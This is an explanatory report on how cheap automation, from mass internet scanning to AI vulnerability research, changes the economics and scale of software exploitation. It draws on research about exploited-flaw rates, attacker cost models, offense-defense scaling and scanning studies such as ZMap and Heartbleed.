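# When cheap automation turns a tolerable offensive activity into a systemic threat: software exploitation from mass scanning to AI vulnerability research

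## What exploitation is, and when it counts as tolerable or systemic

Software exploitation means using a mistake in a program to make a computer do something its owner did not allow, such as giving up files or running a stranger's code. Security specialists call the mistake a vulnerability or flaw, and the code or procedure that uses it an exploit. Criminals exploit flaws to steal data or hold it for ransom, and intelligence services exploit them to spy. Such break-ins happen every day, and so far most societies have coped. Software makers repair the flaws they learn of, victims restore their systems, and insurers pay some of the bills.

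For a long time, attacks were limited because finding a flaw and writing a reliable exploit took skill and patience. From the 1990s on, attackers automated the rest of the work with tools that scan the internet for exposed machines, worms that copy themselves between computers, and exploit kits that unskilled customers can rent. AI models now extend automation to the skilled work. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors the stability of the EU's financial system, stated in its *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026) that exploits which took human experts days or weeks now take AI models minutes or hours. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) of the security firm VulnCheck examined recorded attacks from the first half of 2026 and called the impact of AI "real but modest". Both can be right, because the ESRB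 was describing what models can do, which may be more than attackers have used them for so far.

### The life of a vulnerability

A software flaw begins as a programmer's mistake that ships with the product. In *Windows of Vulnerability*, Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh (2000) named the stages that can follow, counting the mistake itself as the first: birth, discovery, disclosure, correction, publicity, scripting and death. The first three always happen in that order, but the rest can happen in any order. Scripting covers any simplification of the attack, usually a ready-made program, that lets people with little skill carry it out. Arbaugh and his colleagues traced three flaws through these stages using incident reports from 1996 to 1999 held by the CERT Coordination Center, an emergency-response team at Carnegie Mellon University.

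One of the three was in phf, a small directory-lookup program that came with two web servers. It did not check users' input thoroughly enough, so a stranger could run commands on the server. Jennifer Myers found the flaw and described it on a public mailing list on 5 February 1996. Over the next few weeks, IBM and two emergency-response teams published advisories explaining how to correct it. In June, somebody released a script for the attack. Reported intrusions stayed few until August, six months after the correction, then climbed steeply and continued until November 1998. The flaw allowed far more, but the script could only fetch the server's password file, and most reported incidents went no further. Arbaugh and colleagues concluded that the people running the script probably did not understand it.

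The other two flaws followed a similar course. In every case a fix was available at least a month before sites reported intrusions, and the authors concluded that automation, more than disclosure, sets off widespread attacks. Their evidence is limited because they chose the three flaws with the most incidents, so they had no comparison group of flaws that nobody scripted, and because only some victims report intrusions. They also conceded that attackers can script an attack only after a flaw is disclosed, which makes disclosure partly responsible.

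The route from discovery to disclosure is more orderly today. In the process that *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) describes, a researcher who finds a flaw reports it to the vendor, directly or through a coordinator, and commonly allows a fixed period, often 90 days, for a fix. An authorised issuer reserves a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, typically when it accepts the report or confirms the flaw, and publishes the record at disclosure, usually with the fix and a security notice. Large vendors such as Microsoft and Google issue identifiers for their own products. If a vendor does not respond, the researcher can go to an independent issuer and publish anyway.

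In the last stage, users have to install the fix. Many organisations test a patch before installing it, some install it late, and some never do. Publishing a fix therefore starts a period when everyone can read about the flaw and many machines still have it.

Attackers can begin exploiting a vulnerability at any point after its discovery, and the timing determines whether it is called a zero-day or an n-day. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), from Google's threat intelligence group, defines a zero-day as a vulnerability that attackers exploited before a patch was publicly available. Some researchers, including Mosk, use public disclosure as the cutoff instead. An n-day is a vulnerability that attackers first exploit after its disclosure or its fix. According to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*, the security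 firm Mandiant analysed 138 exploited flaws from 2023 and found that 97 were zero-days and 41 n-days.

Much of a vulnerability's history is not publicly recorded. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, collected open records on 3,758 vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation. They found a disclosure date for 98 percent of them but a fix date for only 15.7 percent, and they could not find the date when the vendor first learned of the problem for any of them.

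### How few flaws attackers use

Security specialists say that a flaw is "exploited in the wild" when someone has used it in a real attack on a system without the owner's consent. The best-known list of these flaws is the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* requires each entry to have a CVE identifier, a clear remedy, and reliable evidence that someone ran malicious code on a system without permission. Failed attempts also count, even against a honeypot, which is a decoy machine that defenders set up to attract attacks. Scanning for vulnerable machines does not count, nor does publishing a proof of concept, which is code that shows an attack would work.

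CISA's catalog of exploited flaws covers only products that matter to the US government or to critical infrastructure, as Mell and Spring (2025) note in *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*. VulnCheck and other firms keep wider catalogs. A flaw's absence from any such list means only that its status is unknown.

By most of these catalogs, attackers use about 1 to 3 percent of disclosed flaws. Mosk found evidence of exploitation within three months of publication for 1 percent of recent vulnerabilities. In the database that Bonhomme and Dulaunoy used, 3,690 of 418,263 CVE records, or just under 0.9 percent, had evidence of exploitation in November 2026. Garrity divided the number of new entries in VulnCheck's catalog by the number of new CVEs in the same period. The ratio peaked at 2.7 percent in late 2023 and was about half that in early 2026.

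Wider nets catch more. The security firm Empirical Security, which sells exploitation data, tracks more than 17,000 exploited CVEs and puts the share at roughly 6 percent of those published, according to Empirical Security's *The KEV Paradox*. Mell and Spring took another route, through the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, a public model that estimates each flaw's chance of seeing exploitation in the next 30 days. If those chances over successive windows are p₁, p₂ and so on, and the windows are independent, the chance of at least one exploitation is

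1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

Small monthly risks add up under this formula. One flaw in a WordPress plugin never scored above 16 percent in any window, yet its combined probability of exploitation over twenty windows was 70 percent. Summing these probabilities across all flaws, Mell and Spring expected 1.5 percent of those published since March 2023 to have been exploited by January 2025. The figure rose to 4.7 percent for those published since February 2022 and to 14.6 percent for all CVEs, though they warn that the older scores are less accurate. The "1 to 3 percent" figure therefore reflects exploitation recorded in catalogs, mostly within a few years of disclosure. The true lifetime share is probably higher, but nobody has measured it well.

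Even by the higher estimates, most flaws go unexploited, which largely explains why defenders have kept up. Companies fix about 16 percent of their vulnerabilities each month, according to a figure Mell and Spring cite. That rate is adequate if about 5 percent of flaws are dangerous and the company can tell which, though it would be poor if all of them were. Exploitation is also rarely widespread. *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) cites a finding by the security firm Kenna that only 6 percent of exploited vulnerabilities reached more than one organisation in a hundred.

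The percentage of published flaws that attackers exploit is an imperfect measure of danger because it falls when researchers publish more flaws, even if attackers exploit as many as before. Judging whether AI has made matters worse also requires the number of exploited flaws and, above all, the number of victims.

### The five parts of mass exploitation

In mass exploitation, an attacker uses one vulnerability against every exposed machine within reach, without choosing victims individually. A spy, by contrast, may pick one ministry and work on it for months. Mass exploitation has five parts.

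- **Find a flaw.** The attacker discovers one, or reads about one that somebody else has disclosed. AI models now do the discovering too. Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic released to selected organisations in April 2026, reads a program's code, guesses where it might fail and tests the guesses. Mosk compares this to weeks of work by a skilled researcher.
- **Build an exploit.** Code that works once in a laboratory is rarely good enough. The ESRB uses the word weaponisation for preparing or adapting an exploit so that attackers can use it systematically or at scale. AI models increasingly do this as well.
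- **Locate exposed machines.** Scanning automated this part. It was already common in the 1990s: in the second case that Arbaugh and colleagues studied, a flaw in mail servers, some attackers scanned networks of several million hosts.
- **Deliver the attack.** Worms automated delivery, since each machine that a worm takes over goes on to attack others with nobody directing it. Exploit kits package ready-made exploits together with the means of delivering them, for customers who could produce neither.
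- **Profit from it.** Attackers sell stolen data, demand ransoms or put the machine to work. On VulnCheck's decoy machines in 2026, Garrity saw intruders collect passwords and install software that mines cryptocurrency. Scanning, worms, kits and AI exploit-building do least for this part, which may still need buyers, negotiators and a way to move money.

An attacker needs all five, so automating one of them shifts the bottleneck to another. The phf script made the exploit available to anyone who wanted it, and search engines made vulnerable servers easy to find, so an unskilled person could easily break in. But where the bottleneck is turning access into money, many new exploits may add few victims.

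### Tolerable, systemic, step change

A small company's web server might receive break-in attempts every day, nearly all of which fail. Every few years one succeeds, and the company loses a few days' business, restores its files from a backup and claims on its insurance. The damage would be different if most hospitals in a region ran the same patient-record software and attackers exploited one flaw in it on the same night. The hospitals would turn ambulances away, and the specialists who could restore one of them in a week would have forty calls waiting. Each hospital's loss might look ordinary on its own, but with so many hit at once, there would be nowhere else to send the patients.

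Exploitation is tolerable while victims, insurers and responders can absorb its total harm without changing how the system works. Evidence that harm has exceeded this capacity would include insurers withdrawing cover or excluding whole classes of attack, response firms turning clients away, and organisations taking services offline because they cannot patch fast enough.

Insurance shows why the timing of losses matters as much as their sum. Take 10,000 insured companies, each with a 1 percent chance of a serious break-in this year. If the break-ins are independent, the insurer expects 100 claims and will nearly always see between 70 and 130. If all 10,000 companies depend on one product, and there is a 1 percent chance each year that attackers exploit it everywhere at once, the average is still 100 claims a year, but the insurer can expect no claims in 99 years out of 100 and 10,000 in the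 other. *Cloud failure and cyber insurance* (2026) raises the same problem for outages at large cloud providers, where many simultaneous claims would undermine the risk pooling that insurance depends on.

Harm is systemic when it hits many organisations together, or spreads between them, so that a service society relies on fails. In *The making of a cyber crash*, a paper for the ESRB, Ros (2020) says an event becomes systemic when the system can no longer absorb the shock. Ros also separates flaws found in only one institution from flaws that many share, because attackers can exploit shared flaws in several places at once. Shared flaws are common. In 2022 data cited by Empirical Security, 98 percent of organisations had at some time had a flaw from CISA's catalog on their systems, though such flaws made up only 2.4 percent of all those found.

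People disagree about how bad an event must be to count as systemic. In a 2024 presentation, the ESRB reviewed a series of ransomware attacks on financial firms and found "No truly systemic cyber incidents to date". That bar is high, since the ESRB (2020) had distinguished severe operational disruption from a systemic crisis, in which people lose trust in the financial system. The night of the hospitals would fall short of that bar. It qualifies under the broader definition, for which the things to measure are how many organisations the same attack hit within days, which service stopped, and for how long.

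A step change is a lasting shift in the level or growth of exploitation beyond its earlier trend and normal variation. It isn't necessarily systemic, since attacks could double permanently and still be tolerable. Exploitation could also become systemic for a single week without changing the trend. Identifying a step change requires a record long enough to show normal variation. Charrier and colleagues counted 100 zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. The rise from 2024 to 2025 is not a step change, because yearly totals had ranged between 60 and 100 since 2021. The increase from the lower levels before 2021 is a better candidate, but Google counts only zero-days that someone detected and disclosed, so better detection could explain part of it.

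Record-keeping alone can also create a jump in recorded exploitation. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found that one catalog gained 324 exploited vulnerabilities on 14 October 2023 because somebody had imported years of old observations from Shadowserver, an organisation that runs honeypots. A chart of new entries would show a spike that day, even though attackers had done nothing unusual.

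## Why the cost of each attack decides how many people are attacked

Attackers don't exploit most known software flaws, and they don't attack most people, including many who rarely update their software. Researchers who study the economics of computer security say this is because most possible attacks would lose money. A criminal who wants to profit has to earn enough from the attacks that succeed to cover the cost of all the attempts, including those that fail.

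### Scalable and targeted attacks

In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research divided attacks by how their cost grows with the number of targets. An attack is scalable if one more target costs almost nothing, as with a worm. A targeted attack takes work on every victim, such as reading up on a company's staff before writing to one of them. If C(N) is the cost of attacking N people, then

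C(2N) < 2C(N) for a scalable attack, and C(2N) = 2C(N) for a targeted one.

Herley illustrated the difference with a documented spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned $2,800. If the spammers only broke even, each message cost them less than a thousandth of a cent. The same $2,800 would pay someone at the minimum wage to spend an hour on each of 386 victims, so the spammers reached about 900,000 times as many people.

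Personalising an attack makes it more likely to work. In one experiment that Herley cites, generic phishing emails fooled 16 percent of recipients and personalised ones fooled 72 percent. But a success rate 4.5 times as high cannot make up for reaching so many fewer people. The targeted attacker therefore needs victims who are worth far more than average, and a way to identify them. Wealth is concentrated enough that such victims exist, but hardly anyone else is worth an hour of the attacker's time. By Herley's figures, fewer than 2 percent of Americans have above-average wealth.

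Herley (2016) pointed out in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that scale also has drawbacks, because an attack on millions of people alerts defenders and invites other criminals to copy it. Most techniques cannot scale at all, because any step that needs a person's attention for each target makes the cost grow in proportion to the number of targets.

### Why careless users escape

In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) asked why so many people take bad risks without being harmed. In September 2010, 58 percent of Windows users were still running Windows XP, released in 2001. A year earlier, a security firm had reported that 80 percent of users had an unpatched version of Flash, a common browser add-on. Yet, according to estimates, fewer than 5 percent of users had an account hijacked each year.

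An attacker who studies one person will look for that person's weakest point, so security specialists often judge a defence by its weakest link. Florêncio and Herley argued that this is the wrong test when attackers go after everyone at once. Such attackers choose one method and try it on everyone, so their earnings depend on how well it works on average. Each user's safety then depends on the combined effort of all users, and a person with a terrible security habit is fairly safe as long as few others share it.

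Their example is a bank customer whose password is the name of the family dog. Suppose 1 percent of customers choose such a password. The attacker also needs automatic ways to discover the dog's name and the customer's bank username, each of which might work for 1 percent of customers. That leaves one account for every million customers attacked. If 100 criminals have the same idea, they all break into the same account and share what is in it, unless the bank notices the fraud first.

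The percentages are made up, and most of the paper's examples concern passwords, but the reasoning also applies to software. A program that only a few hundred businesses use can be full of flaws and still be fairly safe, because nobody wants to spend weeks on an exploit with so few places to use it. The program loses that protection once exploits take little work to write.

### Why attackers reuse old exploits

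An attacker whose old exploit still works has little reason to pay for another. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, turned this observation into a model of timing. The attacker pays once for an exploit and then earns money from the machines that have the flaw. Earnings shrink as owners install the fix, until it becomes worthwhile to add a new exploit. In the model, the best time to do so is

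T* = (1/δ) · ln[C/r − δM/(λ + δ)]

where C is the cost of the new exploit, r is the revenue from each machine, M is the number of extra machines the new exploit would reach, λ is the rate at which owners patch, and δ is the rate at which the attacker discounts future income. The wait is longer when exploits cost more, and shorter when a new one opens up many machines that the old one could not reach. A second exploit for the same version of the same program opens up hardly any, so attackers should rarely bother with one.

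Allodi and colleagues tested this on records of attacks against more than a million computers that ran Symantec's security software. The data, collected in July 2013, covered up to three years of attacks on each machine. They paired earlier and later attacks on similar machines and checked whether both used the same flaw. The later attack was as likely to use a new flaw as the old one only when the two were about 800 days apart. Among attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20 percent still used the same exploit. In an earlier version of the work, *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (2015), Allodi and Massacci estimated that an exploit lasts two years before attackers replace it.

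As the model predicts, attackers mostly used one exploit per software version, though the pattern was unclear for server software. The one reported exception is Internet Explorer 7, where attackers used two flaws disclosed 98 days apart. The public exploit for one was little more than a rearranged copy of the exploit for the other, so the second exploit cost almost nothing to develop and attackers had no reason to wait. One pair of flaws is thin evidence, but it is the closest thing in these records to a test of what attackers do when exploits become cheap.

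The study is also limited by its records, which are more than thirteen years old and come from one company's customers, and by its statistical model, which explains only about a tenth of the variation in how many machines were attacked. Allodi and colleagues considered another explanation, that only a handful of people have the skill to write exploits, but thought it unlikely because many sellers compete in underground markets. Which explanation is right may not matter much for the effect of AI, since a model that writes exploits would relieve a shortage of skill as well as money.

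Many security standards assume an attacker who will eventually exploit every serious flaw. In Allodi and colleagues' model, this "all-powerful" attacker is the special case where a new exploit costs nothing. The assumption described mass attacks poorly in 2013, but it would become more accurate if AI made exploits nearly free.

### A worked example

An invented example shows how the two kinds of cost work together. Suppose a criminal wants to break into small businesses through a flaw in their accounting software. Finding the flaw and writing the exploit costs F, which the criminal pays once. This is the fixed cost. Each business attacked costs a further c, the marginal cost. A fraction p of the attempts succeed, and each success brings in g. The profit from attacking N businesses is

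N(pg − c) − F

Suppose the fixed cost F is $20,000, the chance of success p is 1 percent and the gain from each success g is $2,000, so an average attempt brings in $20. If someone has to attack each business by hand, at $50 a time, the criminal loses $30 per attempt, and attacking more businesses increases the loss. If software does the work for one cent, each attempt earns $19.99 and the attack breaks even at about 1,000 businesses. If the fixed cost also falls to $200, it breaks even at 11.

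| Fixed cost | Marginal cost | Average result per attempt, before fixed cost | Targets needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $50 | −$30 | No number is enough |
| $200 | $50 | −$30 | No number is enough |
| $20,000 | $0.01 | +$19.99 | About 1,000 |
| $200 | $0.01 | +$19.99 | About 11 |

Cheap exploits don't help this criminal while each target still costs $50 to attack. Once that marginal cost is low, the fixed cost of the exploit determines which programs are worth attacking. For example, attacking all 300 customers of a booking system would bring in about $6,000, which is worthwhile if the exploit costs $200 but not if it costs $20,000.

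An attack on 11 businesses breaks even only on average. With a 1 percent success rate, it fails completely about nine times in ten. The criminal would have to repeat it with many different programs to make a steady profit, and could afford to do so only because each exploit is cheap.

Earlier automation, such as scanners and worms, mostly cut marginal cost. Exploit kits also spread the fixed cost over many customers, who each paid only a rental fee. AI vulnerability research mostly cuts the fixed cost itself. It should therefore widen the range of software that attackers find worth exploiting, whereas scanning and worms mainly increased the number of victims per flaw. AI could also lower marginal costs by doing the work on each victim that now makes targeted attacks expensive.

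### What still limits scale

The gain from each success falls as attackers succeed more often, although the formula treats it as constant. In bank theft, for example, banks can reverse most transfers, so thieves need "money mules", people who receive the stolen money and send it on in a form that nobody can reverse. Herley noted that a mule is useful only once or twice before transactions start to bounce. Stealing more passwords doesn't produce more mules, and the passwords sell for a tiny fraction of the account balances. Other schemes also earned little. A group of hacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners only $2.7 million.

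These figures are old, and ransomware has since made it easier to get paid, because victims send the money themselves. But extortion takes time. In the invented example, an attack on a million businesses would produce 10,000 break-ins, and a gang that could negotiate 50 ransoms a month would need more than 16 years to get through them. It could sell the access to other criminals instead, though having so much access for sale would lower the price.

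Attackers are also few. Herley calculated that the world's two billion internet users would outnumber even two million cybercriminals a thousand to one. The best victims are hard to identify, too. If one target in 10,000 is worth attacking and one attempt in 20 has to make money, the attacker needs a clue that is about 500 times as common among good targets as among bad ones. AI could ease these limits by negotiating with victims or sorting through stolen files, but an attacker would have to automate that work separately from finding flaws.

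The risk of arrest also adds to the cost of each attack. Florêncio and Herley mention a model by Schechter and Smith in which attackers risk arrest and the loss of their winnings, and that risk grows with the number of attacks because each one can leave evidence. Suppose every attempt in the invented example carried a one-in-100,000 chance of an arrest that the criminal would pay $500,000 to avoid. This would add $5 to the cost of each target, however well the criminal automated the attack. The extra cost is close to zero for a criminal whom no police force can reach.

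None of this arithmetic applies well to spies or saboteurs, who do not need to make a profit.

### Who gains when flaws get cheaper to find

Defenders can search for flaws with the same tools, and a flaw that they find and fix first is no longer available as a zero-day. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, built a simple model of this race. A program has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random and the defender, meaning everyone who wants the flaws fixed, finds D. The attacker can use only those that the defender missed, so the expected number of zero-days is

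A × (1 − D/N)

as long as neither side has found everything. Take a program with 100 flaws and two sides that search equally hard. If each finds 10, the attacker ends up with 9 usable flaws, because the two sides will seldom have found the same ones. If each finds 50, the attacker has 25. After that the number falls. At 90 each, the attacker is back to 9, and at 100 there are none left.

More searching by both sides therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling and find the same pattern in a model of ground invasions. An invader can break through gaps in the front until the defending army is large enough to cover all of it.

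In the model, the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, each flaw takes as much effort to find as the last, and programmers add no new flaws during the search. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that relaxing the first two assumptions does not change the basic pattern. The third matters more for the long run. Searchers might find nearly every flaw in a small program that nobody changes, but a web browser constantly receives new code that brings new mistakes. They conclude that defence would win decisively if defenders could find most of the flaws in their systems faster than new ones appeared. They call the short-term effect of automated discovery ambiguous.

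The model counts a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it, but users can take months to install a fix. That delay may be just as important a problem, because cheap searching could reduce the number of zero-days while giving attackers many more published flaws to use against people who patch late.

### How often two people find the same flaw

Nobody knows how many flaws a program has, so it is hard to measure directly whether searchers can exhaust them. Rediscovery provides indirect evidence, because the fewer flaws a program has, the more often two people searching it will find the same ones. In a 2005 article that Garfinkel and Dafoe discuss, Eric Rescorla argued that attackers are unlikely to have found the flaws that defenders find, and that fixing those flaws therefore does little to reduce attackers' supply.

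Two research groups published conflicting estimates in 2017 of how many software flaws are found by somebody else within a year. The RAND Corporation, a US research institute, estimated only around 6 percent, according to The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought*. A few months later, a group at Harvard estimated 15 to 20 percent for Android and the browsers Chrome and Firefox. In *What You See Is What You Get*, Herr and Schneier (2017) acknowledged two mistakes in the Harvard paper. The revised version, *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017), reported 12.7 percent overall, ranging from 10.8 percent for Chrome between 2009 and 2017 to 21.9 percent for Android in 2016 and 2017.

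The difference matters to governments that keep flaws secret for spying, because a secret flaw is more dangerous to the public if criminals are likely to find it too. In the July version of their paper, Herr and colleagues suggested that up to a third of the zero-days detected each year might be flaws that the US government already held and others rediscovered. That estimate relied on rediscovery rates they later corrected, and on a guess at how many flaws the National Security Agency holds.

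RAND's data covered fewer flaws than the Harvard group's, and in a small set a few missed cases change the result a lot. For instance, 6 percent of 200 flaws is only 12 rediscoveries. Garfinkel and Dafoe nevertheless considered RAND's analysis the most sophisticated available, though not conclusive. Android and the two browsers in the Harvard data attract many searchers, so their rediscovery rates may be higher than those of ordinary business software. Both estimates probably miss cases in which the second finder was an attacker who told nobody.

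In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, the rediscovery rate is the chance that the defender has also found any given flaw of the attacker's. This equals D/N, the share of all flaws that the defender has found. A rate of 6 or 13 percent would put that share far below half, and while it is below half, more searching by both sides still helps attackers. The true share could be even lower, because people tend to find the same easy flaws first, which raises the rediscovery rate. It could also be higher, because RAND's figure covers only one year and some flaws survive for many years.

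Both estimates also date from when people did most of the searching. AI can greatly increase the number of discoveries and may change how much they overlap. If attackers and defenders run the same few models on the same code, they are more likely to find the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that greater overlap favours the defender.

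## Mass scanning: finding every exposed machine

An attacker with a working exploit has to find machines that have the flaw it targets. Scanners automate this search by sending a short message to one internet address after another and recording which reply. Most phones and home computers sit behind a router that discards such messages, so scans mainly find servers, routers, cameras and other equipment that anyone on the internet can contact.

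### What a scan asks of each address

IPv4, the older of the internet's two addressing systems, allows about 4.3 billion addresses. A machine at one of them can offer many services, each on its own numbered port. Secure websites, for example, normally use port 443. A typical scan tries to open a connection to one port at every address. Some machines accept and some refuse, but most addresses give no response.

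An accepted connection shows only that some program is running. To find out which one, the scanner has to connect again and read the program's greeting, which often includes its name and version. For some flaws, a harmless test message can show whether the machine is vulnerable. But an attacker can't learn from the scan how much a break-in would earn, so it is little help to the criminal in Herley's example who has to pick out one good target in 10,000.

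### From weeks to under an hour

For years the usual tool was Nmap, a program for examining a small number of machines closely. In *ZMap*, Durumeric, Wustrow and Halderman (2013) introduced a free scanner of that name for covering the whole internet. They tested both programs on a random sample of a million addresses and estimated from the results that Nmap would need 62 to 116 days to scan the entire internet, depending on whether it resent unanswered messages. ZMap completed a full scan in about 44 minutes, using one entry-level server and their university building's standard office connection.

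Nmap keeps track of every message, waits for the reply and slows down to avoid overloading a network. ZMap keeps no such records. It sends one message to each address as fast as the network card allows and accepts any valid reply that arrives before the scan ends. It contacts the addresses in random order so that no single network receives a flood of messages. Durumeric and his co-authors estimated that this method finds about 98 percent of the machines that would answer.

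The comparison with Nmap overstates the change, because people could already speed up a scan by dividing the work among many machines. In 2010, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, took three months to survey website security certificates with three machines. In 2011, another group did a similar survey in 25 hours with 25 rented cloud machines. With ZMap, Durumeric and colleagues collected the certificates in under 10 hours on a single machine. The 2011 survey had used about 65 times as much machine time.

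Criminals could also scan from other people's computers. *Analysis of Internet-wide Probing using Darknets* (Dainotti, King and Claffy, 2012) described a network of hacked machines that covertly scanned every IPv4 address in about 12 days. After ZMap was released, one person with one server could do the same in a morning. Adrian, Durumeric and colleagues soon raised ZMap's speed to ten gigabits per second, ten times that of the original, in *Zippier ZMap*.

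On 29 January 2013, the researcher HD Moore disclosed several vulnerabilities in software that devices on a home or office network use to find one another. Thirteen days later, using an add-on for ZMap that took about four hours to write, Durumeric and colleagues scanned the internet in under two hours and found 3.4 million devices that were still vulnerable. They pointed out that an attacker could have infected all of them in about the same time.

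### Search engines for devices

*A Search Engine Backed by Internet-Wide Scanning* (Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues, 2015) lists the work that even a fast scan requires, including writing software to query each kind of device, negotiating with network administrators and answering complaints. Their search engine, Censys, does the scanning centrally and lets users search the results. Shodan, an older service, works in much the same way. Anyone can now look up a list of machines running a particular product, and the owners of those machines can't detect the search.

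Defenders use the same data to find their own forgotten servers. *Ten Years of ZMap* (Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues, 2024) reports that more than a dozen security companies have built products on ZMap.

### How researchers watch the scanners

Scanners that try every address also try the empty ones. A network telescope is a block of addresses that no machine uses, with equipment that records whatever arrives there. Nobody has an ordinary reason to contact these addresses, so the traffic is mostly scanning, plus some stray packets from attacks elsewhere. If the telescope covers a fraction f of all addresses and a scanner picks its targets at random, the chance that at least one of its first k probes reaches the telescope is

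1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

*An Internet-Wide View of Internet-Wide Scanning* (Durumeric, Bailey and Halderman, 2014) used a network telescope of 5.5 million addresses, or 0.145 percent of the public IPv4 space. Even a slow scanner sending 10 probes a second has a 99 percent chance of showing up in a telescope that size within about five minutes.

A network telescope never replies to traffic, so it records only the first message and misses any attack that would have followed, as Hiesgen, Nawrocki and colleagues (2022) noted. Honeypots reply, so they can record what a visitor tries next, but each one covers few addresses and has to imitate a product that attackers want to exploit.

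The 2014 telescope study covered January 2013 to May 2014, with the most detailed analysis for January 2014. For that month, Durumeric and colleagues counted 10.8 million scans from 1.76 million machines. They defined a scan as one source trying at least 100 of the telescope's addresses on the same port. They attributed 42 percent of the scans to machines infected with Conficker, a worm from 2008. Among the rest, 0.28 percent of the scans, each covering at least 1 percent of the internet, sent nearly 80 percent of the probes. Shodan sent an estimated 209 billion probes that month from six servers.

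### The first days after a disclosure

In late December 2013, a researcher disclosed a backdoor in home and small-business routers from Linksys and other makers. Shodan began scanning for it within 48 hours. By the end of January, Durumeric and colleagues had seen 22 machines complete 43 large scans, all but Shodan's using ZMap or the similar tool Masscan. Many of the scans came from hosting companies known for tolerating criminal customers. The team concluded that some of those scanning were probably attackers, though it could not establish anyone's intent.

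Heartbleed, which became public on 7 April 2014, was far more serious. This flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, let strangers read parts of a server's memory, including passwords and secret keys. For *The Matter of Heartbleed* (2014), Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues searched recorded traffic from three research institutes and a honeypot in Amazon's cloud. They found no attempt to use the flaw before its disclosure, and the first they found came 21 hours and 29 minutes afterwards, from a machine at the University of Latvia.

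The recordings contained 5,948 attempts from 692 sources, but this total overstates the threat because two-thirds of the attempts came from a website that offered to check servers for the flaw. Only a handful of sources appeared to be scanning the whole internet. The delay of 21 hours is an upper limit, since the recordings covered a tiny part of the internet and somebody may have started sooner elsewhere.

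Large websites reacted about as fast as the scanners. Durumeric and colleagues estimated that between 24 and 55 percent of the HTTPS sites among the world's million most popular were vulnerable at first. Two days later, 11 percent were vulnerable. Progress then slowed. Kudelski Security's *heartbleed lets patch the internet* (2014) reported daily scans of the entire IPv4 internet, which found 1.76 million vulnerable servers on 10 April and still 1.47 million on 13 April. Nearly two months after the disclosure, 3 percent of the popular HTTPS sites remained vulnerable.

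The rush of scans after a disclosure usually dies down sooner than that, within weeks, according to *Have you SYN me?* (Griffioen, Koursiounis and colleagues, 2024), which used telescope data from 2015 to 2024.

### How much scanning there is now

NICT, a Japanese government research institute, runs a network telescope of about 284,000 addresses. Its *NICTER Observation Report 2025* found that each address received an average of 2.5 million packets in 2025, a record, up from 528,000 in 2016. That is one packet every 13 seconds, ten times the rate in 2015 (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, 2026).

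Other telescopes give different growth rates. Griffioen and colleagues measured a thirtyfold increase between 2015 and 2024, from 11 million to 345 million scanning packets a day, although their data exclude two heavily scanned ports that their network began blocking. Results also depend on where scanning is observed. In *A Multi-Cloud View of Internet Background Radiation*, Kempen, Mok and colleagues (2026) compared two telescopes with 336 silent cloud machines over the same period of about two weeks in April 2025. Of the 941,000 scanners they detected, only 0.6 percent appeared in all three places. The overlap was small partly because 336 machines catch few scanners, and partly because some scanners avoid well-known telescopes or prefer address ranges full of cloud servers.

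Much of the growth comes from organisations that survey the internet. NICT classed 55 percent of the packets it received in 2025 as survey scans. Named organisations, led by the security firm Palo Alto Networks and Censys, sent 34 percent of the total. Another 21 percent came from unidentified sources that NICT counted as surveyors because they sent at least 300,000 packets to 30 or more ports in a day. This group could include criminals who scan on that scale.

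The remaining 45 percent is a better guide to attacks, though it also includes stray traffic. NICT's percentages imply that it grew by about 15 percent from 2024 to 2025, while total traffic rose by 2 percent, but a single year's change in one telescope is weak evidence of a trend. Much of this traffic seems to come from older threats. Japan's computer emergency response team, JPCERT/CC, reported in *TSUBAME Report Overflow (Jan-Mar 2026)* (2026) that its sensors still most often detected scans for Telnet, an outdated remote-login service. Some of these scans had traits of the Mirai malware, which infects cameras and routers.

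IPv6, the newer addressing system, has too many addresses for anyone to try them all, so a machine with only an IPv6 address is harder to find. Still, *Unveiling IPv6 Scanning Dynamics* (2025) recorded steady growth in IPv6 scanning at a large web content delivery company between 2022 and 2024.

### Why people tolerate scanning

A probe places almost no burden on the network that receives it, and few networks block them. In February 2014, Durumeric and colleagues scanned the internet simultaneously from the University of Michigan, whose research scans made it the third-largest source of scan traffic they knew of, and from addresses at Georgia Tech that had never sent a scan before. By comparing the replies, they estimated that only 0.05 percent of the address space was blocking Michigan. More than half of the organisations that blocked it had started after more than a year of daily scans,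 which suggests that some networks tolerated the scans because they hadn't noticed them.

Scanning matters more once somebody has an exploit, because every exposed machine is then a possible target, and being hard to find offers little protection. For example, the anonymity network Tor keeps some of its entry points off public lists so that governments cannot block them, but Durumeric and colleagues found 79 to 86 percent of these hidden entry points by scanning.

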